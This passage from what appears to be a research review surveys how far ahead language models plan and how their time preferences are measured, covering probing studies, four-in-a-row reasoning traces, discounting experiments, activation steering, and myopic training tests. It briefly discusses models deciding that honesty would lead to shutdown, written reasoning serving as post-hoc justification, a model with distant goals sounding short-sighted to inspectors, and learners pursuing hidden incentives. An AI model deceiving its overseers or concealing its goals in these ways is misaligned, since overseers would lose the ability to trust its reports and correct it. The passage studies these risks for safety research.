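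As with Leela, how far ahead a language model plans also varies within a single model. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no sign of having chosen "habit" in advance. But the same model sometimes planned when writing code. When asked to sort pairs by their second element, which is numbered 1 because programmers count from zero, it had a feature for the "1" eight tokens before writing it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed.

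In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) also found that planning distance depends on the task. They compressed the network's activity into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes before an answer shared with those for later tokens. The shared information extended further ahead in path-finding than in simple grammar. They also found traces of correct continuations that the model did not write. Their measure avoids some faults of probes, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

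### Tele-Lens: how far ahead a model sees its own reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question, so it matters whether they already have the answer when they start. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) tested this on 12 tasks, from general knowledge to mathematics and logic puzzles. Its probe, Tele-Lens, uses the model's activity at each token of the reasoning to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

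They used Qwen3-32B as released and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained by reinforcement learning on these tasks until its reasoning became much shorter and more direct. They expected the trained Qwen2.5-7B to show about as much advance planning as the tasks allow.

The clearest result came from Parity, which asks whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The models go through the list in writing and keep count. The table shows the probability that the probe gave to the right answer, where guessing gives 0.5:

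| Point in the written count | Specialist Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits still to count | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| One digit still to count | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| All digits counted | 0.97 | 0.94 |

With one digit left, the model has written the running count, and the last digit is in the prompt. It needs one more step to get the answer, but the probe detects no sign that it has taken that step. The probe could be missing something, but the models also score close to chance on Parity when they have to answer without reasoning, so they probably don't have the answer in any form.

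On general knowledge questions, the probe did better than chance from the first few tokens, but its early guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told to reply without reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan. When predicting later tokens, the specialist's probe included the correct token in its top five guesses more than half the time at distances of one and two, and less often at greater distances. Accuracy stayed higher on tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern, but this may be another case of the 0, 2, 4 problem.

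Probes can easily mislead, as the predictions of reasoning length show. The predictions were good for Parity, but a longer list takes longer to count, so a probe could predict the length from the size of the input without any advance knowledge of the whole argument. The predictions were poor in a task about whether two points in a network are connected, where the length of the reasoning depends on the route instead of the size of the input.

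### How many steps fit between two written tokens

Tele-Lens shows what models do when they are free to write. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests models that must answer without writing anything first, and raises the difficulty until they fail. The puzzle is a star-shaped network in which several paths of equal length lead out from a centre. The model receives a list of all the links and the far end of one path, and must immediately name the first stop on the way there. Every first stop looks alike, so the model has to trace the whole path internally.

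The researchers scored only the final answer and trained each model on one path length at a time. They counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than guessing:

| Model | Preparation | Longest internal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Further training on the puzzle | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt only | 7 steps |

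The best models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some with eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps failed. Discovering the method therefore seems harder than carrying it out. Earlier work trained small networks to solve puzzles of at least 15 steps by mixing easy puzzles with hard ones. Real training data also mix easy and hard problems, so these figures are not a firm upper limit for future models.

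The way these networks are built limits how many dependent steps they can compute without writing anything down. A model computes each token in a fixed number of layers. Information can pass from one token's computation to the next, but only up through the layers, and it gets back to the bottom only as a written token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a network's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculate upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Any chain of dependent steps longer than the bound has to go through the text. These bounds can be far above what a model actually manages, and they could be much larger for a network that could feed its internal activity back to itself without writing.

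### Writing the plan down

When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis let models write out their search, the models solved 20-step puzzles, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates. Similarly, in the Parity results, a model that apparently can't look one digit ahead still gets the right answer by writing down each count and reading it back. Writing helps a language model in roughly the way waiting helped the Sokoban network, except that a written plan doesn't fade as it gets longer.

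A short internal look-ahead therefore doesn't limit how far ahead an agent can plan when it reasons in text. The software agent that chooses a database on Monday might compute only a few steps at a time, but it can write down that the data must move to a new server on Thursday, list what the move requires, and choose accordingly. If it saves the list in a file, it can continue on Wednesday even after everything else has dropped out of its working text. The agent's planning horizon is then most of a week, though each step may look only a short way ahead. A developer who wanted to cap that horizon would also have to restrict the agent's written reasoning and notes, and would lose much of what makes such agents useful.

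The same facts are encouraging for oversight. If models have to write out long plans, a person or another program can read them, and Xu, Jettkant and Ruis see their results as support for this kind of monitoring. But a harmful decision may need very few steps, and seven might be enough to work out that an honest answer would lead to a shutdown. Written reasoning can also be a justification for an answer the model had already chosen. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models often wrote arguments for a wrong answer after researchers nudged them towards it. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the look-ahead a model writes down drives its choice.

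These experiments also don't measure the goal horizon, because a model can serve a distant outcome out of habit, like the gardener's apprentice.

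## Reading search depth from play: four-in-a-row

Board games are a good way to test whether a language model acts on the look-ahead it writes down, because each line of a written plan is a sequence of legal moves that researchers can compare with the move the model then plays. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (May 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues ran this test with four-in-a-row, a game psychologists had already used to estimate how far ahead people plan.

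Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so players can't rely on memory alone.

### Inferring depth from people's moves

Psychologists can't see a player's plan, so they build a computer model that plans and adjust its settings until it tends to make the same moves as the person. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that scores positions with a heuristic function, which adds up weighted counts of features such as two or three pieces in a row. The model then builds a tree of continuations, always extending the line that currently looks best for both sides and dropping moves that score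 badly. It also leaves features out now and then, to imitate human oversights.

The researchers fitted these settings separately to each of 40 people. The model then predicted about 41% of the moves it had not been fitted to, far more than chance. They defined planning depth as the number of moves, by both players, in the best line of the fitted model's tree.

In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions. Their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features. Their ratings rose by 90 points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Estimated depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app, and it was greater when players had more time per move. This is good evidence that people plan further ahead as they gain experience.

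The estimated depth of four to six moves is less certain, partly because moves alone don't show when a person stopped thinking. It is higher than players' own accounts suggest and higher than earlier studies found. The model often keeps searching after its decision is settled, and letting it stop early lowered the estimates.

Complete beginners may hardly search. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge 121 mostly unfamiliar board games before playing them. A model that looks one step ahead explained 81% of the variation in participants' predictions of who would win, compared with 65% for a version that searches about five moves deep.

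### From reasoning traces to search trees

Many language models write out their thinking, so researchers can read a search tree instead of inferring one. Chen and colleagues had each pair of 27 models play four games, for a total of 1,404. For 13 of the models, they could get only summaries of the reasoning, or none. From the other 14, they collected 9,696 complete reasoning traces, the texts a model writes before giving its move.

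GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree. The first level holds the moves the model considered for itself, the second holds the replies it expected, and so on. GPT-5 included only moves that the trace named. A person also converted 140 of the traces into trees. The two versions agreed on the deepest level in 98.6% of these traces and on the entire tree in 75%. Most of the mismatches were small.

The deepest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies (half-moves), and individual models' averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. A typical trace therefore lists several possible moves and follows some of them to the opponent's reply. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but once the researchers controlled for this, searching deeper made no detectable difference to how often they won.

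The gap between 1.78 and the human four to six is hard to interpret. The human trees come from a fitted model and may contain lines the person never considered. The machine trees leave out any look-ahead the network does without writing it down.

### Four ways to use a tree

To test whether the deeper levels affected the models' choices, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for choosing a move from a tree. All four use a heuristic function like the one fitted to people.

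- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every legal move by the position right after it.
- The myopic rule does the same, but only for the moves the trace considers.
- The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and passes these values back up. Where the model is to move, it takes the highest value, and where the opponent is to move, the lowest.
- The discount rule mixes the last two. If h is a position's own score, its value is (1 − γ) × h + γ × (the value passed up from below).

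The researchers fit this γ to a player's choices, and it is separate from the discount factor used in training. The discount rule becomes the myopic rule at γ = 0 and the full-tree rule at γ = 1.

Suppose a trace lists two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. The position right after A scores 3, because A makes three in a row, and the position right after B scores 2. After A, one reply leaves a score of 2, but the other blocks the row and creates a double threat, leaving a score of −4. After B, the replies leave scores of 1 and 1.5.

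| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 3 | 2 | A |
| Discount, γ = 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | A |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | B |
| Full tree | −4 | 1 | B |

The preference switches at γ = 1/6. The no-tree rule would also rank A above B, but it might select a third square that does not appear in the trace.

The rules give each move a probability proportional to e^V, where V is its value, because real players are not perfectly consistent. The myopic rule gives A a probability of 73%, and the full-tree rule gives it less than 1%. If the language model plays A, that is strong evidence for the myopic rule. The researchers added up this evidence over all the usable turns of 13 models, leaving out one model that had too few usable turns.

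### The myopic rule predicts best

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for every model. On turns where the two disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was near zero for every model. In people, by contrast, a model that searched predicted moves better than a myopic one.

The fitting method can tell the two rules apart. Chen and colleagues generated artificial moves from each rule, and for 12 of the 13 models the method identified the right rule both times. But this check doesn't rule out that the models follow some other rule. The full-tree rule may also be at a disadvantage if a model explores its favourite move most thoroughly. The rule then scores the favourite after the opponent's reply and the other moves before any reply, which tends to make the favourite look worse.

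A myopic rule can still serve a distant goal. Three in a row is valuable only because it may become four, so a player who chooses moves by a score that rewards it is working towards a win several moves away. The models that won most also gave more weight to the opponent's threats, which partly substitutes for imagining the opponent's reply. These models could have a goal horizon that extended to the end of the game even though their look-ahead depth was short.

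Every rule that used the tree beat the no-tree rule, so the choice of which moves to consider matters. This choice is probably the most important step for models that consider only a few moves, and the traces don't show how the network makes it.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues then tested causes directly by deleting parts of three models' reasoning traces. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role, the first move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it mentioned. The researchers cut selected paragraphs, gave each model the edited trace as its own reasoning and asked for a move. They allowed only 64 more tokens, so the model could not write out a new search.

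| What the researchers removed | Moves changed when they edited the chosen branch | Moves changed when they edited the largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0–60.2% | 0.0–1.2% |
| The same, but with first-level paragraphs restored | 2.5–4.5% | 0.0–2.1% |
| The same, but with paragraphs on the opponent's replies restored too | 2.1–3.7% | 0.0–1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. The written reasoning therefore affects the choice, but almost entirely through the paragraphs about the candidate move itself.

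This doesn't quite prove that the deeper analysis was useless. A paragraph counts as first-level text if it concludes that a move is strong and names no other move, even if the model reached that conclusion by working through the opponent's replies. Deleting the replies afterwards leaves the conclusion in place, so the move stays the same. A stricter test would delete the deeper text before the model writes its conclusion, then let it continue.

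The experiments also cover only one game and only models from 2025 or earlier. In people, planning depth depends on the task. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first attempts at puzzles with planners that looked one to eight steps ahead. The best match was usually the planner that looked just far enough ahead for the puzzle. Language models might likewise search deeper in a game where shallow search hurt their results more.

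### Why choices alone may not reveal a discount factor

The fitted γ also depends on how the researchers assume the models score positions. When they reanalysed the same moves using a more general set of 15 features instead of their heuristic ones, γ was 0 for ten of the 13 models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three.

The same difficulty arises whenever an observer doesn't know an agent's rewards. Suppose the warehouse robot can deliver a parcel now, which is worth 5 to it and leads to nothing further, or drive to the charger. It chooses with the same kind of randomness as the rules above, and it delivers 73% of the time. An observer can work out that charging is worth 4 to the robot, but not why:

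| Robot's discount factor | Reward for charging itself | Reward one step later | How often it delivers | How often it delivers if the later reward rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Any | 73% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 73% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 73% | 35% |

A robot that goes to the charger could have γ = 0.8 and be charging so that it can make deliveries later, or it could have γ = 0 and get reward just for being at the charger. Observing this choice any number of times would not distinguish the two explanations.

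Economists met this problem when they tried to estimate people's patience from decisions such as when to retire. John Rust stated the general result in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much the choices leave undetermined. For any discount factor, any distribution for the random part of people's tastes, and any preferences for one reference option, exactly one set of preferences for the remaining options fits the observed choices. An agent with a discount factor of zero can therefore always explain the data, as Charles Manski had already shown. The problem remains even if the economist knows when the decisions end.

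*Open Problems with Myopia* makes a similar point about AI agents, that every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. Someone who only watches an agent therefore cannot show whether it is far-sighted or myopic without assuming something about its goals. The difference matters when circumstances change. If recharging no longer led to deliveries, the far-sighted robot would stop charging and the myopic one would keep charging.

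### Interventions that separate the two

Researchers can tell the three robots apart by raising the later reward and leaving everything immediate unchanged, as the last column of the table shows. This relies on what economists call an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some factor affects future rewards but not present ones. The researchers must also know how much the robot values the extra reward, which they can find out by offering the same thing immediately. Experiments on choices between money now and money later use the same idea.

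Even a clean intervention may be consistent with more than one discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the restriction it provides generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values rather than to one (leaving aside values very close to 1). Suppose a change adds 1 to the reward one step later and subtracts 1 two steps later. With discount factor γ, its present value is γ − γ², which is 0.16 both at γ = 0.2 and at γ = 0.8, so an impatient agent and a patient one would respond identically. Some problems, including decisions about when to stop for good, do narrow the discount factor to a single value.

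Experimenters can also set the payoffs themselves. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) presents a method for estimating people's planning horizons from a ten-round trust game. The method treats the horizon as a cut-off after which rewards have no weight, separate from the discount factor. Although the payoffs are known, the method still has to estimate how much each player dislikes unequal outcomes.

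Comparing several agents also helps. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can reveal a shared reward function up to a constant. In the first case, the observer must know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) dropped that requirement and found that, with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors fitted the behaviour in practice. An AI developer could train several copies of an agent with different discount factors, but would have to assume that they all ended up with the same goals.

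These methods mostly assume that an agent discounts by a constant factor per step, which is not true of an agent that counts the next n steps in full and ignores the rest. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that when agents don't discount by a constant factor, even complete knowledge of their behaviour is generally not enough to work out which policy would best serve their preferences. A hard limit on an agent's horizon could therefore make its goals harder to infer.

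### When too short a horizon fits best

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an expert's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Most methods take the expert's discount factor as given. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) let it vary in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that a value lower than the expert's own often reproduces the expert's behaviour better.

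The researchers tested this in four kinds of simulated grid, with experts whose discount factor was 0.99. For each of 20 discount factors, the program learned a reward function from a limited number of the expert's actions. The researchers then counted as errors the squares where the resulting policy differed from the expert's. For every amount of data they tried, a discount factor below 0.99 gave the fewest errors. The program could find a good discount factor by setting aside a fifth of the data and checking its predictions against that fifth.

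Xu and colleagues explain this with a bound similar to Jiang and colleagues' 2015 bound, in which a longer horizon allows more policies and so more overfitting. The argument is less convincing here because their proof relies on there being only one possible optimal policy at γ = 0. That is true if the reward function is fixed, but in inverse reinforcement learning the reward is unknown. If it can depend on the action, every policy is optimal at γ = 0 for some reward function, just as a liking for the charger explained the myopic robot's behavior. The experimental result doesn't depend on this step.

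The discount factor that best predicts an agent's behaviour may therefore not be the agent's own. Relying on the best fit would have made these experts seem more short-sighted than they were. The four-in-a-row estimates could likewise underestimate how far ahead the models plan. GPT-5 recovered 97% of the first-level moves that a person found in the traces, but only 84% of those at the fourth level, and the heuristic function only approximates what the models value. If the deeper values contain more error, the fit will give them less weight, even for a player who did use them.

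## Money now or more later: language models' choices over time

Anyone who estimates a discount factor from moves in four-in-a-row has to guess what the player values, because the moves don't show it. Economists avoid part of this problem by offering the same thing, usually money, at different times. They ask people whether they would rather have $100 today or $120 in a year, then vary the amounts and the delay. Researchers now put these questions to language models. If the answers show how much weight a model gives to distant outcomes, they are an easy way to measure its goal horizon.

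### From a choice to a discount rate

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, set out the usual model of such choices. An option that pays r after a delay t has the value

V = λ(t) · r,

where λ(t) is the weight the chooser gives to rewards at that delay. The chooser takes the option with the higher value.

A single choice only puts a bound on the later amount that someone would value the same as a given sum today. Suppose someone prefers $100 today to $110 in a year, but prefers $130 in a year to $100 today. The amount that would make them indifferent is between $110 and $130, and more questions narrow the range. If it is $125, then λ(one year) = 100/125 = 0.8, a discount rate of 25% a year. Repeating this for other delays gives a discount curve.

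Exponential discounting, the kind used in reinforcement learning, has λ(t) = γ^t, so each extra day multiplies the weight by the same factor. Hyperbolic discounting has λ(t) = 1/(1 + kt), so the weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and a larger k means more impatience. Psychologists usually describe people's choices with a hyperbolic curve, partly because people change their minds in a way exponential discounting rules out.

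Take k = 0.1 per day, and a choice between 100 and a payment of 120 that comes ten days later:

| When the 100 is due | Value of the 100 | Value of the 120 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| In 40 days | 20 | 20 | Either |
| In 100 days | 9.1 | 10 | 120 |

Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the 120 while both payments are far off. Once the 100 is less than 40 days away, they want the 100 instead. This switch, called a preference reversal, can't happen with exponential discounting, because the 120 is worth 1.2 × γ^10 times as much as the 100 however long both are put off.

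An agent with a hyperbolic discount curve could be very impatient about this week and still act for the sake of something years away. At k = 0.1, a reward ten days away has half its full weight, and one 1,000 days away still has about 1%. An exponential discounter that also halves the weight in ten days would give the more distant reward a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. Hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity over an endless future, so they have no equivalent of the exponential discounter's effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

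### What the models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the later amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. They then compared how well exponential and hyperbolic discount curves fitted these estimates. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve badly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse.

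Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on future value. A hyperbolic discount curve doesn't show this by itself, because it can be steep. For example, Rios-Sialer and colleagues give a discount rate (k) of about 0.013 for people on a standard 27-question test. With time measured in days, as is usual for that test, this rate makes $100 in a year worth about $17 today. The trend with model size also leaves out every model whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

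In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of those trials, and then found the annual interest rate that best matched all the answers. At 5%, for example, a model should take the $100 if the payment a year later is below about $105 and wait if it is above. The reliability score is 1 minus the distance between the model's actual choices and the pattern implied by the best-fitting rate.

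| Model | Implied annual interest rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |

Newer models were generally more consistent. When Fish and colleagues told the models which interest rate the user wanted, all 15 that were still available applied it correctly at least 90% of the time (the company had withdrawn the sixteenth). When they gave the user one of 36 names, the results hardly changed, and differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation.

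These results don't show whether GPT-4o discounts hyperbolically, because the researchers fitted only constant interest rates. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was especially impatient over one month, as a hyperbolic discounter would be, but Fish and colleagues point out that a fixed cost of waiting would have the same effect.

Smaller open models did much worse in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, January 2026), which tested the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on sums of up to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. The researchers predicted the chance that a model would choose the later payment from the length of the wait and the percentage by which that payment was larger. Anyone who discounts the future should require a larger percentage for a longer wait. Most of the surfaces fitted to the models' choices didn't show this, and Qwen3-4B apparently required less compensation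 for longer waits. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, although its indifference points changed when the researchers switched off its written reasoning.

A discount rate for Qwen3-4B from this test would therefore mean very little. The newer commercial models give stable results, but these may not reflect patience. If GPT-5's 4.9% were its own discount rate, its effective horizon would be about 20 years. More likely, it compared the offer with what the user could earn on savings. Someone who can borrow at 5% should choose $110 in a year over $100 now, however impatient they are, because they can borrow about $104 today and repay it from the later payment. Good financial advice depends on the interest rate and hardly at all on the adviser's own patience.

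### Telling a model to be patient

A single instruction can change the answers of some models. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. Each model had to name the first of eight questions at which it would switch to the later payment, and the researchers converted its answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They told the models to be future-oriented in one condition and present-oriented in another, and a model's discount factor could differ by at most 0.33 between the two.

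Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before they answer, came close to that shift. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, while the smaller Llama model's answers were scattered.

The two models that followed the instruction to "be future-oriented" also chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister, and sooner ones when told to imagine living through a disaster. They gave patient answers when told to act as an AI. Those answers might reflect their own preferences or just how they expect an AI to answer, as with the finance minister. The other models' choices are also hard to interpret, because a model that can't follow that instruction may not have understood the choice at all.

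### Time preference inside the network

If a network's internal activity carries a time preference, researchers might measure it without relying on the model's answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for one in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that doesn't write out its reasoning first. Probes on layer 26 could tell short-term from long-term options with 99.2% accuracy. The researchers also swapped activity between prompts to see which parts of the network changed the choice. Attention layer 24 and some later layers had the clearest effects. Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, about half the network. The same region also carries information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, so it isn't dedicated to time preferences.

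The prompts mentioned deadlines from seconds to centuries, and the network's activity was arranged roughly in order of deadline. At the tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, the activity instead fell into two groups, one for choosing the sooner option and one for choosing the later.

To test whether the model's internal activity affects its choice, the researchers used a method called steering, adding a pattern for "long-term" to that activity. Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22, and the best setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by 3.4. When they added the opposite pattern, the model's free text focused more on immediate triage. Making the edit even slightly stronger reduced the quality of the output.

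Another test in the study shows that the model may make little use of this information. The researchers set a deadline and offered the model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the ten-year payment 47–53% of the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose the payment that could meet the deadline in 95–100% of cases. The smaller Claude models apparently used a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines.

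A model can therefore represent a deadline without the deadline affecting its choice, much as the chess network sometimes found the right move but played a different one.

In August, Mráz and Shenk (2026) got larger effects with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They averaged the model's internal activity over long-term answers, such as "What position we want in 10 years", and subtracted the average over short-term ones. None of the training questions was a choice between sums of money. They used the difference between the two averages to steer the model while it advised a user whether to take money now or later, with delays from one hour to ten years.

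| Steering | Later payment needed for each dollar now (average over delays) | How often the model chose the later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Towards short-term | $8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | $2.67 | 54.7% |
| Towards long-term | $1.12 | 80.4% |

Random edits of the same size had smaller effects and no consistent direction. The transfer from general statements to money is good evidence that the pattern is related to time. But the pattern may also reflect urgency or abstraction, since long-term answers tend to be more abstract. The edits were also large, more than a third the size of the activity they changed. Mráz and Shenk didn't test whether telling the model to think long-term would have worked as well.

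### From answers to conduct

GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve could come from reproducing how people usually choose, without any preference of its own, since its training text is full of human decisions and psychological research on them. But copying people's choices can't be the whole explanation, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that language models' discount rates on the 27-question test were three to eight times lower than people's. Models may have learned more from advice about saving than from what people actually do with money.

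The wording of the question matters too. Mazeika and colleagues ask which outcome the model would prefer, while Fish and colleagues ask it to choose for somebody else. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that the dollar values six models put on items depended on how the researchers asked, sometimes enough to reverse which offer the model preferred. Fish and colleagues say it is an open question whether the interest rates they found hold in other contexts.

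Some evidence suggests that models' stated preferences predict their other answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest just over 60% of the time. This result links two kinds of answer, and the models never had to carry out a choice.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer to measuring actual behavior by making 20 models do the tasks they chose. The models tended to choose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. The researchers didn't test time preferences, but they cite earlier work that found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) and *Mind the Gap* (2026) also cite studies in which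 models' stated preferences differed from their choices.

The steering experiment comes closest to linking time preferences with planning. Mráz and Shenk had their steered model plan trips for 180 requests and counted how many commonsense checks the plans passed. Moderate steering towards the long term raised the score, while steering towards the short term and the strongest long-term steering both lowered it. So a change that makes a model's answers about money more patient can also affect how well it plans. But the steering could simply make the model more systematic, so a better itinerary isn't evidence that the model cares more about the last day of the trip. Nobody has worked out which checks changed.

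*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) replaces the single question with a sequence of decisions. Agents decide minute by minute, alongside other agents, whether to keep waiting for a reward, and the benchmark records how long they wait. This measures actual waiting, although minutes in a game are very different from a week of office work.

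A stronger test would estimate an agent's discount rate from its answers and use that rate to predict its behavior. *Why wait?* (2026) works out a suitable case, in which a reward grows steadily until somebody collects it. If the reward is worth 1 at step 1, 2 at step 2 and so on, an agent that discounts at a constant 5% per step should collect at step 20, and one that discounts at 10% should collect at step 10. Researchers could ask a model about sooner and later rewards, let it decide when to collect, and then steer it to see whether its answers and its waiting time change together. They would have to make sure the reward mattered to the agent and the prompt didn't tell it how long to wait.

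None of the studies above did this, and none offered a model anything it would actually receive, either during its episode or afterward. An inspector who relied on such questions would also be trusting the model's own account of itself. One sentence of instruction was enough to make DeepSeek-Reasoner sound short-sighted, and a model with a distant goal could sound short-sighted without being told to.

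## A test that short-sighted learners can fail: the prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

A simple enough game can show whether an agent gives up something now for more later, without anyone asking it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built such a game to check whether training at γ = 0, which counts only the immediate reward, produces short-sighted behaviour. It often does, but they found two ways in which learners that never count later rewards can end up acting as if they did.

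### Changing the task instead of solving it

A problem with recommendation systems led to the game. Suppose a news site trains a program to predict which article each visitor will click. Its accuracy can rise because its predictions improve or because visitors become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second case auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's inputs that the system's own behaviour causes. A crash-prediction program trained in summer also faces new inputs in winter, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the program didn't cause the change in weather. Auto-induced shifts can be desirable. A good collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it crash less.

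Changing the inputs can only improve later performance, so a learner that ignores the future has no reason to do it. That makes myopic training look like an easy remedy. To describe how the remedy can fail, the paper distinguishes three things about an incentive:

- It is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
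- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

If some visitors are harder to predict than others, the news program has an incentive to drive them away. A developer who trains it at γ = 0 leaves that incentive in place and hopes it stays hidden. Even if the incentive is revealed, the program may not pursue it, for instance because it can't work out which articles put people off. Krueger and colleagues therefore wanted a task so easy that any learner would pursue an incentive once it was revealed.

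### The game

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating, but it moves the agent to the upper row for the next step, where every reward is 1 lower. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating gives up 1/2 now to gain 1 a step later, which is worth γ today, so it is the better choice only if γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect, and defecting counts as a pass in this test.

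The agent observes nothing, not even its last move, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Its look-ahead depth is zero, so if it cooperates, the cause must be how training set that number.

In a second test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's entire variance from the next round.

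### Adding a process that copies the winners

Krueger and colleagues first trained the game-playing agent with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely the more reward it earns. At γ = 0 the agent learned to defect, which counts as passing. The plain learner in the prediction test also passed.

They then added population-based training, which developers use to tune learning settings automatically by training many learners side by side. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then slightly changes the tuned setting, here how fast each learner learns. The reward stayed the same and each learner still trained at γ = 0, but large populations often failed both tests.

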